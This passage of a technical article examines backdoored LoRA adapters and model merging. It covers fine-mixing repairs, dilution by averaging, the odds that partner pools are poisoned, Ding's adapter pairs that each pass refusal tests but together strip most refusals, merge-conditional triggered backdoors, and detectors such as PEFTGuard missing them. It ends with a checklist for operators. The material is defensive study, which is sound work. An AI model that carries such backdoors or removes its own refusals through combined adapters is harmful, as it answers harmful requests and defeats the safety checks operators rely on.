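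λ(W0 + Δ) + (1 − λ)W0 = W0 + λΔ

Mixing an adapted model's weights with those of its base is the same as scaling down the adapter's update, which weakens both the skill and the backdoor. Training on clean examples then restores the skill, but it shouldn't restore the backdoor because none of those examples contains the trigger.

The test used an adapter that classifies film reviews. With a clean adapter, the attack success rate (ASR) was 4.6%, so a perfect repair would lower the ASR to about that level.

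| Repair | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.88% |
| Training on clean examples | 9.80% | 93.92% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0% | 64.56% |
| Fine-mixing | 7.20% | 96.12% |

Fine-mixing gave the best balance between lowering the attack success rate (ASR) and preserving accuracy, but clean training alone accounted for most of the drop in ASR. Mixing lowered the ASR by a further 2.6 points and kept accuracy about two points higher. DPO trains a model to prefer some answers over others, and this version used examples that contained the trigger. A user who doesn't know the trigger couldn't prepare those examples, and DPO lowered accuracy so much that the adapter would be useless anyway.

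Clean training looks much better here than in Huo and colleagues' experiments, where it barely changed the ASR. This is probably because classifying reviews competes with the backdoor over the same labels, as in the RoRA tests, while solving maths problems doesn't compete with a jailbreak. The 7.2% result is therefore encouraging for classifiers, but not a good reason to expect the same for a chat adapter.

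Fine-mixing assumes that the base weights and the small dataset are trustworthy. If the base has a backdoor, scaling down the adapter does not remove it, as the formula shows. If the dataset contains the trigger with the attacker's label, the final fine-tuning step could restore the adapter's backdoor after mixing has weakened it. The user also needs suitable data for the task.

### Diluting a backdoor with other adapters

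Someone without such data could try merging instead. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) describes two ordinary reasons for merging models. Averaging several models trained for the same task can improve performance, and merging models trained for different tasks can combine their skills.

Arora, He and colleagues proposed merging as a defence in *Here's a Free Lunch: Sanitizing Backdoored Models with Model Merge* (2024). *BadJudge* (2025) cites it as experimental support for merging as a defence on language tasks. *DiffSafeMerge* (2026), which deals with backdoors that merged image models inherit, also cites it.

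The hope is that clean partners will dilute the backdoor. Suppose several adapters classify film reviews, and a score above zero means "positive". A certain negative review contributes −4 with any of them. One adapter has a backdoor that adds 12 when the trigger is present. If the user averages n adapters, including the bad one, the score for the triggered review is

−4 + 12/n

The bad adapter alone gives a score of 8. Averaging it with one clean partner gives 2, so the label is still wrong. Two partners bring the score to 0, and three bring it to −1, which is correct. Every adapter scores the review itself at −4, so averaging preserves that value, but only the bad adapter responds to the trigger, so each added partner reduces the trigger's effect.

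Averaging works much less well in three situations:

- **The partners do other jobs.** A partner that writes poems contributes nothing to the score. The total is then (−4 + 12)/n, which is positive however many partners there are. Only the base model's own judgement could tip it back, and by then averaging has diluted the skill as well.
- **The user adds the adapters at full strength.** People who want to collect skills often do this, and the trigger then keeps its whole push of 12. This is one reason why backdoors can survive merging with task adapters, as in *LoRATK*.
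- **The partners share the backdoor.** If half the adapters respond to the same trigger, averaging only halves its push, and 6 still outweighs 4.

Real models are not linear, so the exact crossing point in this example does not generalise. But *BadJudge* similarly describes the backdoor weakening as the compromised model's share of the mix falls. That study merged two poisoned models that evaluate other models' answers, with equal weight, and still treats merging as a defence. Partners may therefore not need to be free of poisoning, provided that they don't all respond to the same trigger.

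Sun and colleagues remark that merging complete models often weakens a backdoor, while attackers can easily combine backdoored adapters with benign ones. The difference between averaging and adding may also explain this contrast.

A user who only wants to dilute an adapter can scale it down without partners. Running it at a quarter of its strength is the same as averaging it with three adapters that do nothing, and it requires no trust in third parties. Partners are worth adding only if they perform the same task, so that averaging preserves the skill. In that case, if the user has good reason to think one of the partners is clean, they might simply run that one instead.

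Instead of searching for suitable existing models to merge with the suspect one, a user can merge in a partner built for the purpose. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) notes that few defences exist for merged models and proposes training a set of weights to counter the backdoor, then merging it into the suspect model. Removing the backdoor is difficult, according to the paper, because the weights behind it are hard to separate from those that do useful work. The user also has to trust whoever built the partner and the data used to train it.

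### The odds that every partner is clean

Merging an adapter with strangers' adapters means treating them as a trusted pool. If each stranger's adapter independently has a 0.1% chance of being malicious, the probability that a pool of n contains no malicious adapters is 0.999ⁿ.

| Adapters in the pool | Chance that all are clean |
|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5% |
| 10 | 99.0% |
| 100 | 90.5% |
| 958 | 38.3% |
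| 1,000 | 36.8% |

The row for 958 matches the number of adapters that Liu, Je and colleagues collected for their merging experiments. The 0.1% rate is invented, and nobody knows the real one, but the calculation shows how a tiny risk per file becomes substantial across a large collection. A pool of 100 has nearly a one in ten chance of containing at least one bad adapter.

One bad adapter in 100 may not matter much if the user averages all of them, because it has only 1% of the weight. It matters more if the user picks only a few partners and the bad adapter is among them.

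The larger weakness is the independence assumption, under which finding one malicious adapter doesn't change the probability that the next is malicious. This might be roughly true if unconnected people each made a rare bad decision, but not if one attacker controls many accounts.

Imagine a site with 20,000 adapters, 20 of which are malicious. The overall rate is exactly 0.1%. A user wants five partners that suit one base model and one task, and only 40 adapters on the site qualify. If the malicious ones are scattered at random, five choices are all clean about 99.5% of the time. But if one attacker published all 20 for that very task, half of the 40 candidates are bad. The chance that five random choices are all clean is then

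(20/40) × (19/39) × (18/38) × (17/37) × (16/36) ≈ 2.4%

The site's overall rate hasn't changed, but the attacker has put the bad adapters where this user will look. These adapters could also share the same trigger, which is when averaging helps least. Opening many accounts is not hard, as the game-cheat campaign showed by using 175.

Honest publishers can also break the assumption. If 20 people train adapters on the same poisoned dataset, all 20 adapters may acquire the same backdoor. A user who wants independent partners should therefore look for adapters with different authors, training data and data sources. Different account names are weak evidence of any of these differences.

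Checking each partner separately is not enough either, because a backdoor can stay dormant until someone merges the model. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) studies this kind of attack and recommends testing for backdoors both before and after merging.

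## Adapters that are safe alone and unsafe together

Adapters that behave well alone can be unsafe together, so testing each one separately does not justify assuming that the combination is safe. In *Colluding LoRA*, Ding (2026) made pairs of adapters that each leave a model's refusals intact but together remove most of them. The attack needs no trigger in the user's text. Once an operator loads both adapters, the model answers plainly worded harmful requests that it would refuse with either adapter alone.

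In Ding's scenario, the attacker can study the base model's public weights and upload adapters, but can't change the base model, the repository's scans or the user's software. The attacker also has to get people to load both adapters, for example by presenting them as a set or by recommending one on the other's page.

### Two useful adapters, three base models

Ding tested one pair of adapters on each of three chat models: Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. One adapter made the model write in the style of Shakespeare, and the other was for school mathematics. The harmful requests came from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. In the table, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of these requests that the model answered, according to a classifier published with HarmBench.

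| Base model | Requests | No adapter | Style adapter | Maths adapter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | AdvBench | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | AdvBench | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | AdvBench | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 3.1% | 4.6% | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | HarmBench | 11.5% | 10.5% | 4.0% | 68.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | HarmBench | 5.6% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 60.5% |

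With LlamaGuard 3 as a second automatic judge, the pairs' ASR on AdvBench was 98.2% to 100%, and each adapter alone again scored 0%. LlamaGuard 3 labels answers unsafe more readily than the other classifier. On HarmBench, it flagged 25% to 32% of the unmodified models' answers, while the other classifier flagged 3% to 12%. The table's lower figures are therefore more conservative.

The HarmBench rows also better indicate how the attack would work on unfamiliar requests, because Ding used other AdvBench requests to make the adapters. The AdvBench percentages are all consistent with a test set of 56 requests. With a set that small, a score of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

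A user who tested either adapter alone would probably have found that it worked as advertised. On Llama 3, the style adapter cut perplexity on Shakespearean text from 15.91 to 5.64, and the maths adapter cut it on maths problems from 3.49 to 2.03, though lower perplexity on maths text doesn't prove that the model solves more problems. Together, the adapters kept most of both gains. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, stayed within about 1.3 points of the base model's on all three models, and no combination refused more than 3.4% of ordinary requests.

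### Why two passes do not make a third

As a toy example, suppose a model refuses a harmful request as long as a certain score is above 0. The base model scores 1.0, and each of two adapters subtracts 0.6.

| Adapters loaded | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | Refuses |
| Either one | 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 | Refuses |
| Both | 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2 | Answers |

Both adapters pass because the tester sees only whether the model refuses and doesn't notice that each uses up more than half of the safety margin.

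This can happen without anyone planning it. Four adapters made in good faith that each subtract 0.3 would also bring the score to −0.2. The result also depends on how strongly the user applies the adapters. If the user averages the two adapters from the table instead of adding them at full strength, they subtract only 0.6 in total and the model still refuses. If the user runs just one of them at double strength, the score falls to −0.2 and the model answers.

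The example is too simple in one respect. It implies that each adapter alone makes the model somewhat less safe, but on Llama 3 both adapters made the model refuse more HarmBench requests than it did without them. Real networks allow this because the effects of their layers multiply. Take two layers with weights U and V, and suppose one adapter adds C to U and the other adds D to V. For an input x, and leaving out the non-linear steps between layers, the output is

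(V + D)(U + C)x = VUx + VCx + DUx + DCx

No test of one adapter alone can measure the last term, because it exists only when both adapters are present. Ding's adapters each changed every layer, so their interaction is more complicated, but it includes the same kind of term.

Ding looked for the interaction by gradually changing each adapter's strength and measuring the probabilities the model gave to a refusal and to a harmful answer. With either adapter alone, refusals stayed about as probable as in the base model, but harmful answers became somewhat more probable. Testers might therefore get an early warning by measuring those probabilities instead of only counting refusals. Nobody has tested this as a detector, and ordinary adapters may well cause the same shift.

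### Controls and detectors

Merging can weaken safety behaviour by accident, so Ding used an unrelated programming adapter as a control to check whether the effect came from this particular pair. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for Llama 3 on HarmBench requests.

| Adapters loaded | ASR |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6% |
| Programming | 16.0% |
| Programming and style | 16.4% |
| Programming and maths | 4.3% |
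| Style and maths | 60.5% |

Adding the style adapter to the programming adapter made almost no difference, and adding the maths adapter lowered the ASR, so the matched pair's result is not a general side effect of loading two adapters. On its own, the benign programming adapter nearly tripled the base model's ASR, an example of ordinary safety drift, and it looked more dangerous by that measure than either adapter in the malicious pair.

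Ding tested only one control adapter on one base model, which isn't enough to show how often two adapters made without malicious intent would have a similar effect by chance. Ding also didn't report what happens when a user loads the matched pair with a third, unrelated adapter, although many people would encounter the pair this way.

Ding tested the two Llama 3 adapters with PEFTGuard, a detector that classifies an adapter from its weights, and it labelled both benign. Ding notes that nothing resembled these adapters in PADBench, the pool on which Sun and colleagues trained the detector. The result fits PEFTGuard's poor record on unfamiliar backdoors. The pool also labels each adapter separately, and "clean" is arguably the right label for an adapter that does no harm by itself. PEFTGuard could in principle classify the sum of two corrections, because it has the same shape as a single correction.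 The detector would then need a training pool with labelled examples of harmful combinations, and nobody has published such a pool.

Ding also compared the adapters with the safe direction that Safe LoRA uses for repairs. Most of their scores fell between those of a benign adapter and a harmful one, but the benign and harmful scores were too close together for any threshold to be reliable.

### Checking 10,000 adapters, or 49,995,000 pairs

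A repository could respond by testing combinations. With 10,000 adapters, the number of pairs is

10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000

The last column of the table assumes that one check takes a minute on one machine, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| What the repository checks | Number of checks | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| Each adapter | 10,000 | 7 days |
| Each pair | 49,995,000 | 95 years |
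| Each set of three | 166,616,670,000 | 317,000 years |

Ding argues that this makes exhaustive checking infeasible. That is true for larger sets but less clear for pairs, which 100 machines could check in about a year. The repository could also skip pairs that don't share a base model. If the 10,000 adapters were split evenly among 20 base models, only 2,495,000 pairs would remain, and 100 machines could check them in under three weeks.

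However, each new adapter would have to be checked with every existing adapter for the same base model. If there are already 500, the next one would need 500 new checks instead of one. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of adapters, and Hugging Face has far more than 10,000 adapters. Each pair can also behave differently at different strengths, so one check per pair isn't enough.

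Checking every pair of adapters would still miss an attack that needs three. Ding tested larger sets on Llama 3 and found an attack success rate of 65.4% with three adapters and 65.1% with four, while each adapter alone averaged 0.6% or less. But Ding points out that users are less likely to combine all the adapters in a larger set.

### Why the user's problem is smaller

A user only has to run one test, on the combination they are about to use, instead of checking all 49,995,000 pairs.

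Ding's attack is unusually easy to catch once the adapters are combined, because there is no trigger to guess and the ordinary comparison for safety drift is enough. The lowest attack success rate for any pair in the results was 47.8%. If each answer is independent, a model with that rate has about a 0.15% chance of refusing ten harmful requests in a row. Giving a few dozen such requests to both the base model and the combined model would expose the problem in minutes.

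The attacker also needs the user to choose the right set. Picking two of 10,000 adapters at random gives a 1 in 49,995,000 chance of getting a particular pair. Real users choose by purpose, which helps the attacker. Suppose users want one maths adapter and one style adapter, and 40 of each suit their base model. If they choose at random, 1 in 1,600 would get the malicious pair, or about six in every 10,000. If the malicious maths adapter's page recommends the style adapter, and one in ten users who choose the maths adapter follow the advice while the rest still choose at random, the number rises to about 31. These figures are invented, but they suggest that an attacker would depend heavily on recommendations. A careful user can treat such a recommendation as a warning sign when both adapters come from an unknown account.

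The motive for such an attack is also unclear. Someone who only wants harmful answers can retrain an open model on their own computer. The attack makes more sense against someone else's service, such as a company's public chatbot, but operators of such services have the most reason to test before release.

The practical danger from Ding's pairs seems modest for anyone who tests the finished system. It is much greater for an operator who tests adapters when they arrive but never tests what the server runs.

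### Backdoors that need both a merge and a trigger

Testing the combination works much less well if the merged model misbehaves only when the input contains a trigger. *From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) studies this case. The attacker releases several models that seem harmless, each for a different task. The backdoor appears only after someone merges them, and only the trigger activates it.

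The experiments used 12 datasets and covered image classifiers, BERT, and two larger language models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B. For the two larger models, each half of the attack was an adapter. Before merging, the attack success rate was no better than random guessing, which is about 10% on an image test with ten categories. After merging, it was close to 100%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs was comparable to that of normally trained models both before and after merging.

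Wang and colleagues tested four common merging methods, and the backdoor generally survived wherever the merged model still performed well on its ordinary tasks. In tests on the image classifiers and BERT, it also survived when they merged in additional clean models, so adding clean models may not dilute a backdoor.

Wang and colleagues compare earlier attacks to pouring sewage into beer, where one bad ingredient spoils the mixture and testing each ingredient would find it. They compare this attack to dropping Mentos into Coke, where the ingredients are harmless until combined. The detectors they ran on the separate models did not reliably identify them, even when the detectors had generous knowledge of the attack.

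Wang and colleagues recommend checking the safety of the merged model. This is necessary because the backdoor isn't active before the merge, but the user still doesn't know the trigger. Testing with a few dozen harmful requests, which would be enough to expose Ding's pairs, would therefore probably miss this backdoor.

### The same effect in whole models

*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that merging complete models can produce an effect like Ding's, again without a trigger. The researchers altered pairs of models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. Once merged, the altered pairs gave harmful answers to between 71.9% and 85.4% of AdvBench requests, compared with 1.9% to 24.0% for merged pairs of the unaltered models.

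The altered models were easier to detect when tested alone than Ding's adapters. One Llama 2 model's rate of harmful answers rose from 3.1% to 26.3%, and one Llama 3 model's from 1.0% to 23.3%, so the claim that the models stay comparably safe before merging holds for only some of them. Their general abilities also declined, and a buyer comparing models would notice that one Mistral model's MMLU score fell from 64.1% to 48.1%.

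The results also depended on how the user merged the models. Where no setting is stated, Li, Zhang and colleagues report the one that gave the most harmful answers. The effect was small when they applied the combined changes at no more than 40% strength, and 20.0% of Llama 3's answers were harmful. On Mistral, a 60–40 mix gave 84.8% harmful answers and a 90–10 mix gave 46.9%. A safety test at one set of merging weights is therefore poor evidence about another.

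Li, Zhang and colleagues then tried safety-aware merging, an existing method that uses safety data to choose how much of each model to include. It gave nearly all the weight to one model and almost none to the other. They count this as a failure of the defence because the user doesn't get a balanced merge. But a user who cares more about safety than about the second skill could reasonably call it a success, since the method avoided the dangerous mixture. It would be a better defence if it also warned the user that it had found no safe balance.

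### What an approved list certifies

Suppose a company tests 20 adapters, records their hashes in an approved list, and lets its staff load any of them. If the tests were good, the list is evidence that each adapter is safe by itself with the base model used in the tests, but it is not evidence about any of the 190 pairs that staff could load together.

Stricter rules for entry to the list don't change this. Both adapters in Ding's pair could have valid signatures, matching hashes and good test scores, so the list's owner would have made no mistake in approving either one.

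A small list makes the problem manageable. At one minute per check, the company could test all 190 pairs in about three hours and all 1,140 sets of three in 19 hours. Testing every possible combination of the 20 adapters would take about two years, so the company would still need to limit how many adapters staff can load at once. It could also approve combinations on request and have the server reject all others.

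A check of a combination would have five parts:

1. The operator fixes exactly what will run: the base model, the hash of each adapter, the strength of each one, and the merging method.
2. The operator gives the same harmful requests to the base model, to the model with each adapter alone, and to the full combination, then compares the shares that each one answers.
3. The operator tests the combination's skills and gives it harmless requests that sound dangerous, in case it has become useless or overcautious.
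4. The operator searches the combined model for triggers, with a scanner or a list of candidate phrases. This is the weakest part, for the same reasons as with a single adapter.
5. The operator approves that exact combination and repeats the check if anything in it changes.

The second part needs a limit that the operator sets in advance. A rule against any increase in harmful answers would have rejected Ding's benign programming adapter, but a limit loose enough to accept that adapter would also allow some real damage.

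### Who offers such a check

No major repository or serving system appears to check whether adapters are unsafe in combination. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that the site runs every file in a repository through a malware scanner each time the publisher changes something. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes an additional service from JFrog that looks for malicious code in model files. Both services examine files, so they don't test how even one adapter behaves, let alone two together.

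Combining adapters is an ordinary feature. Hugging Face's *Model merging* documents a function that combines them in one step, and its *Merge LoRAs* recommends merging as "fun and creative" to people who generate images. The manual page that Debian distributes for llama.cpp, a program for running models locally, says users can repeat the adapter option to load several adapters at once.

LoRAX, a program for serving many adapters from one base model, is the hardest case for an operator. According to Predibase's documentation page *Merging Adapters*, whoever sends a request can choose several adapters to merge for that request alone and set the strength of each. The page describes four merging methods but no safety check on the result. In its example, one adapter runs at a strength of 2.0. The advice to test a combination before deploying it doesn't help much here, because the combination may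 not exist until the request arrives. The operator would have to restrict callers to combinations and strengths that someone has already tested.

Other systems avoid much of the problem by applying only one adapter to each request. In vLLM's documented request format, the caller names a single adapter, and SGLang's *LoRA Serving* likewise matches each input to one. A list of individually tested adapters suits these servers much better, because they run each adapter alone, as it was tested.

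That holds only if the base model does not already contain an adapter. People often merge an adapter into a base model and publish the result as a new model. If an operator attaches one approved adapter to such a model, the server will list only that adapter, but both will affect the answers. The operator therefore has to test each adapter on the exact base model that the server uses, and retest it if that base changes.
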